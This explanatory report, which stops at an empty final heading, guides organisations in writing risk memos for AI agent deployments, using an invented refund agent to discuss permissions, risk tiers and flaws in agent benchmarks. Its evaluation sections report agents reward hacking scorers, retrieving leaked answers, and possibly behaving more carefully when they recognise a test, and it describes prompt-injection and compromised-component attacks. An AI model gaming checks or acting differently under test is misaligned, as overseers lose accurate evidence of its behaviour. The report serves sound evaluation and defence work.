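# Writing a Risk Memo for an AI Agent Deployment: Reliability, Prompt Injection, Evaluation, Cost and Accountability

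## What an agent risk memo is and who uses it

An agent risk memo is a short document an organization prepares before it lets an AI agent start work. Its author sets out what the agent may do, what could go wrong, how good the evidence on each risk is, and whether to go ahead. Its reader is whoever can approve or reject the deployment, such as a head of customer service, a chief information officer or a board committee. Many organizations now face that decision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents.

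The rest of this report uses one invented example. An online retailer wants an agent to handle refund requests. It would read customers' messages, look up their orders, apply the refund policy, pay refunds of up to $100 and pass larger ones to staff.

### From language model to agent

A language model takes in a text prompt, produces text in response, and stops. On its own, it keeps no memory between calls. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and acting on their results. A tool is any function that outside software will run when the model calls it, such as a database query, a web search or a payment.

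Suppose a customer writes that a jacket arrived torn and gives the order number. Software around the model builds a prompt from the retailer's instructions, a list of the available tools and the customer's message. The model outputs a structured request to look up the order. The software runs the query, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then outputs a request for the refund policy and, in the next round, a request to pay $64 to the customer's card. The software sends the payment, the model drafts a confirmation, and the loop ends. Throughout, the model produces only text, and the software carries out the requests in that text, including the payment.

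That other software, called the harness, surrounds the model and supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits. Studying the model can't show whether the retailer's $100 cap is a check in the harness that blocks any larger payment or a sentence in the instructions, which the model might not follow.

Engineers do not all use these words the same way. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's technology regulator, opens by acknowledging that there is no consensus definition of an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a narrower usage in which "harness" means only the loop that calls the model and runs its tools, while "scaffold" covers the instructions and tool descriptions. The broad sense, in which an agent is a model plus a harness, is enough for a risk memo. It also fits the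 official US description in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), where an agent system consists of at least one generative model and the software that equips it with tools. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes the harness from two things that people often confuse with it. The environment is the world the agent acts in, here the order database and the payment system. The platform is the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent.

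The memo needs to cover the harness because it changes what the agent can do. Liu describes an early demonstration on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. GPT-3.5's score rose from 48.1% to 95.1% when engineers put it in a loop that let it revise its work, which was better than the stronger GPT-4 did in a single attempt. That was an old model on small problems, and nobody should expect a doubling today. But scores still change in newer tests such as WildClawBench, which keep the tasks the same and swap the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* concludes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together. A memo therefore needs to name both to identify the agent it covers.

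### Why acting through tools changes the risk

A chatbot's bad advice usually causes harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent can act directly. Staufer and colleagues contrast a chatbot that writes malicious code for a person to run with an agent that hacks a website by itself. Similarly, if a retailer's support chatbot misreads the refund policy, a customer gets a wrong answer that a clerk may correct, whereas a refund agent that makes the same mistake pays out money. When NIST asked the public about agent security, it also made this distinction, asking about systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves and excluding chatbots that aren't set up to act autonomously.

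Tools also give outsiders a way in. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, contains a scenario close to the retailer's. An organization uses an agent to sort support tickets and retrieve account information. It adds a third-party scheduling component without a thorough review and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent relies on stored permission decisions instead of checking each request afresh, the attacker can move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The faults all lie in permissions and system design, so a more capable model would not have prevented the attack, and a benchmark of the model would not have revealed the faults.

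An agent's early error can also carry through to later steps. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little stock. A refund agent that misreads a delivery date can apply the wrong policy, pay the wrong amount, send a confident confirmation and close the ticket before anyone checks. The written record may not show the error. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A booking agent can announce a flight when the database holds no reservation. Similarly, a refund agent can promise a refund that isn't in the ledger, so a tester has to check the ledger.

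IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and an agent's tools affect both. An agent that can only read the orders table cannot corrupt it. If the same model can also write to the table and browse the open web, a mistake can do more damage and attackers have more chances to cause one. The memo has to concern a particular job because the same model can be a small risk in one job and a large risk in another.

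### Two release decisions

A release decision is the choice to let an agent, in a stated configuration, act on real accounts, files or people. Developers and deploying organizations both make release decisions, but theirs differ enough to need separate names.

Public release is a developer's decision to offer a model or agent product to the public. The developer cannot know what its customers will connect the product to, so it tests for broad dangers and common kinds of misuse, and may publish the results. Workflow release is an organization's decision to use an agent in one of its own processes. A retailer, for example, knows which database the agent will query, what the refund policy is and roughly how much money a bad day could cost, but it usually cannot see inside the model.

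The five-part memo is for workflow release. It borrows methods of measurement from public release, such as tests of how long a task an agent can finish and how often an attack succeeds. It also borrows the practice of setting a pass mark before anyone sees the results. In *New Paper*, their summary of a study of agent reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan urge deployers to consider such pass marks in the form of reliability thresholds that an agent must meet before it leaves the sandbox, much as aviation requires certification before service.

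The retailer also cannot rely on the developer's results alone. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. They found safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it, for only four. They counted only public documents, and a vendor may have run tests that it shows only to customers under contract. They also left out specialized products, so a vendor's dedicated refund agent would not be in their sample. The buyer still has to ask, and what to ask for is unsettled. In January 2026, NIST was still asking the public which documents from model developers would help the firms that build on their models.

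The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A refund agent handles personal data and moves money, so on a plain reading of that advice the retailer should not deploy one. IMDA takes a graded approach, in which the organization weighs the risk of each use and limits what the agent may do until the remaining risk is tolerable. One of its case studies shows how an organization can release an agent with different permissions for different tasks. Dayos, an enterprise software company, scored every type of internal IT ticket before its ticketing agent went live. The agent now resolves about 60% of tickets without an engineer, proposes fixes that an engineer must approve for another 30%, and does not handle the remaining 10%. The memo presupposes the graded approach, since a blanket rule would make it unnecessary.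 The decision-maker should still see the agencies' advice, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the agent to handle money.

Not every experiment needs a memo, because staff now build small agents for themselves on low-code platforms and most of these do little harm. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) offers a workable rule that formal review should start once an agent interacts with enterprise systems, operates across teams, or takes actions with significant legal, financial, security or similar effects. The refund agent meets the last condition as soon as it is deployed.

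In the Forum's scheme, engineers supply the technical description and known limitations, while the business unit that will use the agent defines its role and the limits of its authority. Risk, compliance and legal staff then review the memo. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners expected executives to look for ownership and overall risk, and security staff to look for details they could turn into technical controls. A memo can serve both groups if it gives the recommendation first, followed by evidence an engineer can check.

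### How the memo differs from its neighbours

Several kinds of document already describe AI systems and their risks, and a deployer will come across most of them. They differ mainly in the decision each one supports.

| Document | Who writes it | For whom | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's developer | Engineers and researchers comparing models | Which model to build on |
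| System card | The developer of the model or product | Customers, outside researchers, the public | Public release |
| Agent card | Usually the agent's builder | Technical, security and management staff | How to register, connect and restrict the agent |
| Impact assessment | Usually the organization that will use the system | Oversight bodies, managers, sometimes the people affected | Whether the effects on people are acceptable |
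| Safety case | The system's developer or operator | A regulator or senior safety reviewer | Whether the system is safe enough for a stated setting |
| Risk memo | The team that wants to deploy the agent, with its engineers | The person who can approve or refuse | Workflow release |

Model cards give a model's intended use, test results and known limits. System cards cover the risks and safeguards of a whole system. Both are useful to the retailer as evidence, but neither specifies what its agent may do with its customers' money. *Policy Cards* (2025) notes that such documents describe how developers trained or tested a system, but not how it must behave under the rules of a particular deployment. It proposes a set of machine-readable rules that the running system has to follow. A risk memo, by contrast, is prose, so a limit stated in it has no effect until an engineer builds that limit into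 the harness.

Of these names, "agent card" varies most in meaning. The World Economic Forum uses it for the builder's technical description of an agent's components, tools, memory and intended behaviour. Staufer and colleagues use it for profiles they compiled as outsiders from public information. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* wanted something like a nutrition label, with the agent's level of autonomy and proof that it has only the access it needs. This last version overlaps with the memo's description of the agent, so a retailer that already keeps such cards can copy the relevant entries into the memo.

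Impact assessments and safety cases come from older traditions of public administration and safety engineering. An impact assessment starts from the people a system will affect. For example, it might examine whether the refund agent would turn down customers who write poor English more often than others. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The memo's practice of tying each claim to a piece of evidence comes from the safety case. But a safety case is meant to support a conclusion of safety, whereas a memo's author may recommend against deployment and must also deal with cost.

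The five-part memo combines published research, developers' system cards and existing authorization templates. No standards body has issued it, and writing one does not fulfil an organization's duties under laws such as the EU AI Act. The closest existing document is the Forum's authorization profile, which records what one agent may do in one workflow. The Forum presents even this profile as an early contribution towards a standard.

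### The five questions

The author of the memo has five questions to answer:

- How long a task can the agent carry through, and how dependably?
- Who can hijack it?
- What do the test results prove?
- What does a completed task cost?
- Who answers for the outcome?

An agent that can handle a routine refund, which might take a clerk four minutes, may fail at a dispute over a lost parcel, which might take an afternoon. It may also fail tomorrow at the same refund it handled today. Hijacking here mostly means prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a message or attachment and the agent follows them against the wishes of the people it works for. The question about tests is how far trial results apply to the retailer's own customers and systems. Cost includes model fees, failed attempts, and the hours staff spend on review and repair. A named person has to accept whatever risk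 the safeguards leave.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort agent risks differently, into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Those categories suit an engineer deciding where to put a control, while the memo's questions suit someone who has to approve or refuse the deployment. The memo includes cost because the human checks that make an agent safe can also make it more expensive than the clerks it was meant to relieve.

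A single benchmark score is not enough to answer any of the memo's five questions. If a vendor reports that its agent passes 90% of the tasks on a customer-service benchmark, that average does not show whether the failures cluster in the longest tasks, or whether the agent fails the same tenth of tasks every time or any task one time in ten. Rabanser and colleagues ran 14 models five times per task on a general-assistant benchmark and a customer-service one, and found outcome consistency scores between 30% and 75%. Newer models may be more consistent, but an average would not show it. The score does not measure resistance to hijacking unless the test included an attacker, and in the usual customer-service simulation a second language model just plays a customer. The score applies to one model and harness, tested in a fictional shop with its own refund policy, and does not show how closely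 that shop resembles the retailer's. It also leaves out how much the failures cost to fix and who will take the call when the agent has refunded the wrong customer.

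## Describing the agent, its permissions and its irreversible actions

The memo first describes the agent's model and harness, the workflow it joins, the systems it can reach and what it may do in them. The later success rates, attack tests and costs apply to that combination, so nobody can interpret them if the description is vague.

### Why the memo assesses a deployment

A model that only summarizes complaints for a manager becomes riskier once it can email customers, edit order records and pay refunds, even though its benchmark scores stay the same. The World Economic Forum attributes much of an agent's risk to its architecture and permissions. In its playbook, teams therefore specify the system's design before they classify its risk.

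*Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* (Duet, 2026) describes two agents that the start-up Andon Labs put in charge of real businesses. Mona ran a café in Stockholm and Luna ran a shop in San Francisco, both using models like Claude Sonnet. Mona ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match the menu it had designed, and Luna struggled to set prices that fitted demand. Duet, who heads data and AI innovation at the Forum, blames unclear boundaries and loosely defined objectives. That explanation is only partly convincing, because a purchase limit would have made Mona's mistake cheaper but wouldn't have made the supplies match the menu. Permissions limit the damage from bad decisions but don't improve the decisions, so the memo also needs evidence of how well the agent works.

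If several agents share a model, one weakness in it can affect all of them at once. The memo should record the exact model version so that staff can find every affected deployment.

### The refund agent in numbers

The refund agent and all its figures are invented. The retailer first planned a $100 cap on refunds but raised it to $200 while drafting the memo. The agent would handle 10,000 emailed cases a month. A clerk can finish the simplest cases in about four minutes, but a typical case takes 12.

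| Time a clerk needs | Share of cases | Cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 70% | 7,000 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 25% | 2,500 |
| More than 60 minutes | 5% | 500 |

This agent has several of the risk factors that IMDA lists. It handles personal data, takes in text from strangers, moves money and sends messages that nobody can unsend. However, it has only a few tools and follows a written refund policy, which lowers its risk.

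### The Forum's authorization profile

The memo's author can use the Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile to structure this description. The profile has seven sections, each with its own completion test. Sections D and E have one test for the design and another for release.

| Section | What it records | When it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's mission and the tasks inside and outside it | The organization has approved the mission, limits and escalation triggers, and has named a deployment owner |
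| B. Operating context | The workflow, users, systems, types of data and jurisdictions | The deployment owner has accepted a description of the whole workflow |
| C. Authority and consequential events | What the agent may do freely, may do on conditions, and may never do | Every consequential event has a checkpoint and an approver, and the agent's initial authority has explicit limits |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means of holding the agent to section C | Design: every limit has a technical enforcement point. Release: the controls work in production, normal operation cannot bypass them, and engineers have tested how to pause the agent and revoke its access |
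| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | The tests, the pass marks and the conditions for granting more authority | Design: the team has justified a risk tier and set the level of evidence it requires. Release: the agent has met the pass marks, and the results identify the configuration tested |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Live activity, incidents and every material change | Monitoring is live, staff have practised escalation, and the log contains the starting configuration |
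| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization | Approvals, review dates and events that force a new review | The deployment owner and the risk owner have signed, along with any security or compliance staff the risk tier requires |

Teams work through the profile in three phases. In the first, system design and assessment, they complete sections A to C, design D and E, and work out who must sign G. The deployment owner and risk owner then approve the draft. In the second phase, prepare and deploy, engineers build the controls and test the agent in a sandbox, a copy of the working environment where it cannot do anything irreversible. They also turn on monitoring and collect the signatures. The last phase, monitor and improve, continues for as long as the agent runs. Staff keep section F up to date, revise C to E as needed based on experience, and hold the reviews scheduled in G. Each phase ends in a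 gate, and a team that doesn't meet the gate's conditions returns to earlier steps.

The test for section D requires that no critical limit depend solely on AI-based oversight. The retailer could have a second model screen refund requests for fraud, but ordinary code in the harness has to enforce the $200 cap.

Section B assigns the deployment to one of three context tiers, according to the organizational and platform boundaries the agent crosses. It needs care because outsiders may still have plenty of chances to influence an agent in a low tier. The refund agent would probably fall in the lowest tier, since it works inside the retailer's own systems, yet anyone with an email address can send it text.

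The profile's main weakness is that it requires pass marks without suggesting what they should be. A retailer could complete all seven sections with a pass mark of 60%. The profile also has no entry for how long a task the agent can manage, and it makes cost-per-task thresholds optional. The memo has to add both measurements.

### What Google's and Microsoft's forms leave out

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is much shorter. It has seven yes-or-no questions for security staff, such as whether the agent has its own identity with narrow permissions and whether anyone has tested it against prompt injection. It then shows which safeguards against rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure are in place and which need attention. The form has no list of actions, risk tier, named owner or cost, and it doesn't record what the prompt injection test found. Google offers it as a way to start conversations,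 and the retailer could use it that way before drafting the memo.

Microsoft's *AI Agent Impact Assessment Template* comes closer to what the memo needs. Its ten parts cover whether each decision is consequential and reversible, which actions need approval and from whom, who signs off, and when to review the agent again. It also goes further than the Forum on fairness, with questions about which protected groups the agent might affect and whether anyone has tested for unequal outcomes. But it has no fields for success rates, task length, cost per task or the results the agent must achieve before release.

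Microsoft's template also defines "consequential" narrowly, following Colorado's AI Act, which covers decisions with significant effects on consumers in fields such as employment, housing and financial services. A wrong $180 refund for a jacket might not qualify, so the retailer could honestly tick "No" for every refund the agent makes. The memo should use the Forum's broader definition, which also includes customer-facing effects, because the refund agent's mistakes will mostly be small and numerous.

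### Writing the register of actions

The core of section C is a register of consequential actions. For each action, the Forum asks why it is consequential, whether anyone can reverse it, which checkpoint it must pass, who approves it and what the escalation path is. The author can start from the list of tools in the harness, because the agent can act only through them. One tool may need several rows. For example, the retailer's email tool can wrongly confirm a refund or wrongly refuse one, and these errors do different harm.

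A checkpoint is a condition that must hold before the action goes ahead. It can be a person's approval, but the Forum also accepts fixed rules in code, especially at high volume. When code does the checking, the retailer's register lists the person who approved the rule as the approver.

| Action | Possible harm | Can the retailer undo it? | Checkpoint | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order record | The agent sees another customer's details and repeats them in a reply | Not once the reply has gone | The harness opens only orders from the sender's own account | Privacy lead, for the rule |
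| Pay a refund of up to $200 | Money goes out on a false or mistaken claim | Only if the customer returns it | The harness checks the amount, the order, earlier refunds and the day's total | Refunds manager, for the rule |
| Recommend a refund above $200 | A clerk pays a large sum on bad advice | Yes, until the clerk pays | The payment tool rejects the amount and the case goes to staff | Refunds clerk, case by case |
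| Confirm a refund | The customer receives a promise of money that never arrives | No | The harness fills in a fixed template from the payment ledger | Customer service manager, for the template |
| Refuse a refund or write a reply outside the templates | A customer loses money owed, or the retailer makes a promise it must keep | Partly, if someone notices | A clerk reads the message before it goes out | Refunds clerk, case by case |
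| Change an order or payment details | A fraudster redirects a later payment | Partly | Prohibited: the agent has read-only access | Nobody |

The first row is included because two steps that are harmless alone can cause harm together. Reading an order changes nothing and replying to a customer is routine, but an agent that does both can leak an address. IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which engineers map how untrusted data could move through a system. The same map helps the memo's author find such combinations.

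Not everyone would accept the second and fourth rows. IMDA gives payments and outgoing messages as examples of irreversible actions that an organization might hold for human approval. If the retailer did that for every case, staff would have to approve at least 10,000 messages a month. The Forum warns that at high volume such approvals can become routine and reviewers may start deferring to the agent. For small refunds and template replies, code is probably the better check because it applies the same test to every case. But code can't verify that the jacket was really torn, so the memo should list false claims as a remaining risk.

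The refund agent also takes irreversible actions far more often than most agents seem to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public programming interface and found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. In the torn-jacket case, two of the refund agent's four tool calls, the payment and the confirmation, are irreversible. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's own model made the ratings and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may make many small edits in one job. Still, the low average shouldn't reassure a decision-maker, because this agent's job is to pay people and write to them.

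### From the register to a risk tier

A risk tier is a grade that determines how much evidence and oversight a deployment needs. The Forum wants teams to justify the tier and match it to the organization's existing risk categories, but it supplies no formula. The *AI Risk Assessment Template*, part of a governance framework for financial firms last updated in January 2026, offers one way to calculate a grade. It takes a weighted average of five categories, each scored from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Data and regulatory risk are weighted 25% each, operational and security risk 20% each, and reputational risk 10%. A weighted average of up to 1.5 counts as low risk.

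Consider an agent with high security risk and low risk in everything else. Its score is

0.20 × 3 + 0.80 × 1 = 1.4,

so the template classes it as low risk. An agent whose only high rating is for data scores exactly 1.5 and gets the same result, even though the template gives that rating to agents that handle customers' personal data. The template does withhold its one-page checklist from agents that deal with customers or regulated data. But that changes only the length of the assessment, and the classification stays low.

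It is safer to grade each row of the register and give the whole deployment the highest grade among the actions it permits, because averaging hides the item that the decision-maker most needs to see. The retailer can adapt the questions that Dayos, the software company in IMDA's case study, asked about its IT tickets: how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An action belongs in Tier 1 if the harm is small and fully reversible, in Tier 3 if the harm is large and hard to reverse, and in Tier 2 otherwise. The answer to the question about review helps the retailer choose the checkpoint.

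A single wrong refund looks like Tier 2, because it costs at most $200 but the retailer can't count on getting it back. However, the agent handles about 333 cases a day, so if it misread the policy the same way every time, it could pay out as much as $67,000 before the next morning. That potential loss puts the action in Tier 3, where Dayos doesn't let its agent act at all. A daily limit on total refunds, set a little above normal payouts, would bring it back to Tier 2. IMDA describes a similar control at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the company declares a ceiling for the bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin.

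A leaked address is also Tier 2, and the agent has no permission to change payment details, so the whole deployment is Tier 2. Dayos has an engineer approve every Tier 2 action, but the retailer would let code approve small refunds. Because this control is looser, the retailer needs stronger test results. The memo should give both grades, Tier 3 without the daily limit and Tier 2 with it, so that whoever accepts the remaining risk can see how much the grade depends on that limit.

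### When the approval stops applying

The Forum also asks for a misuse boundary statement, which sets out the conditions that put a deployment outside its intended use. The retailer's might read:

> This approval covers refund requests that our own shop's customers send by email. It does not cover phone calls, live chat or goods from other sellers. The agent may not pay more than $200 per case, pay into any account except the one used to pay for the order, or change an order record. The approval lapses if anyone removes or raises the daily refund limit.

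Under the Forum's scheme, the organization must authorize the agent again when its scope, context, tools, authority or risk tier changes, and after incidents or drift in its behaviour. Microsoft's list of triggers has major version changes, policy updates, incidents, changes in regulation and an annual review, but not new tools. If a team connected the refund agent to the gift-card system, nobody would have to look at the agent again until the annual review, unless somebody called the connection a major version change or a policy update.

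Some changes leave the agent's permissions the same but make its test results out of date. If the retailer switches to a newer model, the agent can still pay no more than $200, but the tests were run on the old model. The team has to repeat them before it can rely on the approval. Correcting a typo in a reply template needs only an entry in the change log. The retailer should decide in advance how to classify each kind of change, because people who want a change will be inclined to call it minor.

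Other changes come from outside the retailer. A vendor may update a model it hosts, so somebody at the retailer has to watch for new versions. IMDA reports that a team at PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, does this for its internal report-writing agent and puts updates through the firm's normal change process. If fraudsters learn that no person looks at claims under $200, they will send more of them, and the false-claims risk in the register will grow even though the agent and its permissions haven't changed. The first sign might be a rising share of claims just below the cap, so the memo should name that as a reason to review the approval.

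## What the test results rest on

The retailer's approval covers one model in one harness, and the memo has to describe the test results just as precisely. Before relying on a vendor's success rate, the retailer needs to know whether the answer key was right, whether the model had already seen the answers, which harness the model ran in and how many tasks the test included. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found faults large enough to reverse the ranking of models in widely used agent benchmarks.

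### Wrong answer keys

τ-bench is the best-known public benchmark that resembles the retailer's job. A language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop, the agent looks up records and makes changes, and a program compares the final database with an answer key. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, checked every task by hand and found keys that broke the benchmark's own policies. In one airline task, the policy allowed compensation for a delay only if the customer changed or cancelled the flight. The customer wanted to do neither, yet the key had the agent send a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed.

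*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks contain errors. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answer keys, clarified vague instructions and ran three models on the original and revised tasks.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
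| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first among the three models, so a company that had chosen among them by the original scores would have picked the wrong one. Newer models have since replaced all three. On the retail tasks, which had fewer errors, GPT-5 rose only from 77.1% to 81.4%.

A faulty test can also make an agent look better than it is. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. The tasks it passed asked for things the policy forbids, and the scorer only checked that the database hadn't changed. The retailer's own test could have the same flaw, because an agent that never pays a claim will be correct on every claim that should be refused. The memo should therefore report a do-nothing agent's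 score alongside the real agent's.

Careful checking before a benchmark's release reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. Three engineers had reviewed each of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Of these, 59.4% had material faults, such as tests that required a function name not given in the problem. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI didn't choose the 138 problems at random. But even if all the other problems are sound, about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty.

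OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. It then audited that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's automated review had flagged 200 tasks, and its engineers had flagged 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, put the unsolvable share at 15% to 24%.

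Professional auditors disagree this much about programming tests, so two refund clerks will sometimes disagree about whether to refund a torn jacket. The retailer should have two clerks separately decide the right outcome for each test case, then settle their differences before the agent runs.

### Answers the model has already seen

Contamination means test material reaches the model before or during the test. OpenAI looked for it by using one model to question others about SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a short hint, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. All the frontier models OpenAI tested had been trained on at least some of the problems or solutions.

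A model can also look up the answer while it works. Hyrax (2026) summarizes an analysis by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, of Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks, the model had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the public web. When Cursor blocked both sources, the score fell only 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, so the model could apparently solve many of the same problems unaided. Counting copied answers therefore exaggerates their effect on the score, and a second run with both sources blocked measures it better. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying.

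The retailer's past cases are private, so a model is less likely to have trained on them, but the answers can leak in other ways. If engineers replay last month's cases against today's order database, the record may show the refund that a clerk eventually paid, so they need to restore each order to its state when the customer wrote. The harness can leak answers too. Princeton withdrew one agent's results from its leaderboard for *TAU-bench Airline* in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. A retailer would make a similar mistake if its engineers rewrote the instructions after studying the failed cases and then reported the score on those cases. The retailer should withhold some cases from the engineers until the final test.

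### Cheating on the scorer and recognizing a test

Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the intended work. Zhu and colleagues found that it was possible in SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark that kept its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent could replace the files without the password and score 100% without completing any task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that searched for such flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. The system found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on most of the benchmarks without solving any tasks.

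That search established what an agent could do if directed to work on the scorer. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested whether agents take shortcuts during ordinary work by planting some in artificial data-analysis tasks. Across seven frontier agents, 57.1% of runs ended in reward hacking. Prompting the agents to care about validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, which shows that telling an agent not to cheat is a weak control. The researchers call their result a lower bound on how often agents will exploit an available shortcut, but that seems too strong because a planted shortcut may be easier to find than an accidental one.

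The memo should therefore report whether anyone read the transcripts and how cheating was counted. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, describes a good procedure. Language models read every trial, and people checked each suspected exploit against the agent's commands. An attempt counted as cheating only if the commands showed its purpose, but it counted even if the agent later reversed it or a safeguard blocked it. The researchers listed eleven borderline cases separately. Such rules also affect published estimates of the length of tasks that agents can complete, which come mainly from METR, a research organization that tests AI models.

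The risk of cheating is another reason to score the refund agent from the payment ledger. If the scorer counted every closed ticket as a success, the agent could score well just by closing tickets.

A model might also recognize that it is in a test and behave more carefully than it would with real customers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from exploiting a scorer and does not measure it. This behavior is harder to detect than an exploit because the model need not do anything wrong in the test, so reading transcripts for exploits won't find it. The retailer can remove obvious clues, such as customers called "Test User" or accounts with no order history. It can later compare the agent's error rates in the sandbox and on live cases. A higher live rate could have other causes, such as harder cases, but it would still be a reason to stop relying on the sandbox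 figure.

### What the harness adds to a score

One model can get very different scores on the same benchmark, even when the tasks are sound and the runs are honest. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's September 2026 model on two harnesses, at several levels of reasoning effort.

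| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The model's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. Those scores come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. The model scored higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

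OpenAI had described the cause in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in settings that favour its models, but its argument is a good one for anyone deploying an agent, because OpenAI uses these settings in its own products. ARC Prize keeps a common harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, which is also reasonable, and now publishes both sets of results.

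Scores from different harnesses shouldn't appear side by side without a label. The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only the 7.8% came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage had made this mistake.

The retailer should test the agent in the harness it will use in production. If that harness drops the oldest messages from a long dispute, the agent could lose the first email, where the customer described the damage. It could then refuse a valid claim that it would have handled correctly in the vendor's demonstration.

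### Checklists and automated audits

Zhu and colleagues turned the faults they found into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers task validity (an agent can succeed only if it has the ability under test), outcome validity (a pass means the agent really succeeded) and reporting. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their scoring, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. Adapted to the refund agent, the most useful checks are these:

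- Each run starts with a fresh copy of the order and payment data, and the agent cannot reach the answer key.
- The key accepts every correct outcome. If the policy allows a refund or a replacement, either one passes.
- The scorer looks for changes that should not have happened, such as a second refund on another order.
- The report includes the score of a do-nothing agent, the uncertainty in each result and any known faults.

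*Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents can improve published machine-learning results, applies the checklist to itself. A separate agent does the scoring on data that the tested agent cannot reach, and another agent inspects each run for cheating. The main gap the paper acknowledges is that it has no results from human researchers for comparison. A checklist that a benchmark's builders fill in themselves is weak evidence of quality, but an acknowledged gap at least shows readers where to be careful. The retailer can fill that gap in its own test because it has its clerks' past decisions to compare against.

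Language models can help check the cases. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used a Claude-based auditor to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major issues in 25.7% of all tasks, 20.6% of agent and tool-use tasks, and 42.2% of safety tasks. These rates may be too high. In three trials against lists of known faults, only 41% to 58% of the auditor's findings exactly matched a listed fault, although at least one list was incomplete. Such a tool is better for choosing which cases a person should recheck than for deciding which to delete. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that auditing 50 complex biology tasks cost under $15, so at a similar rate the retailer could screen 200 refund cases for less than $60.

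### How much 200 cases can establish

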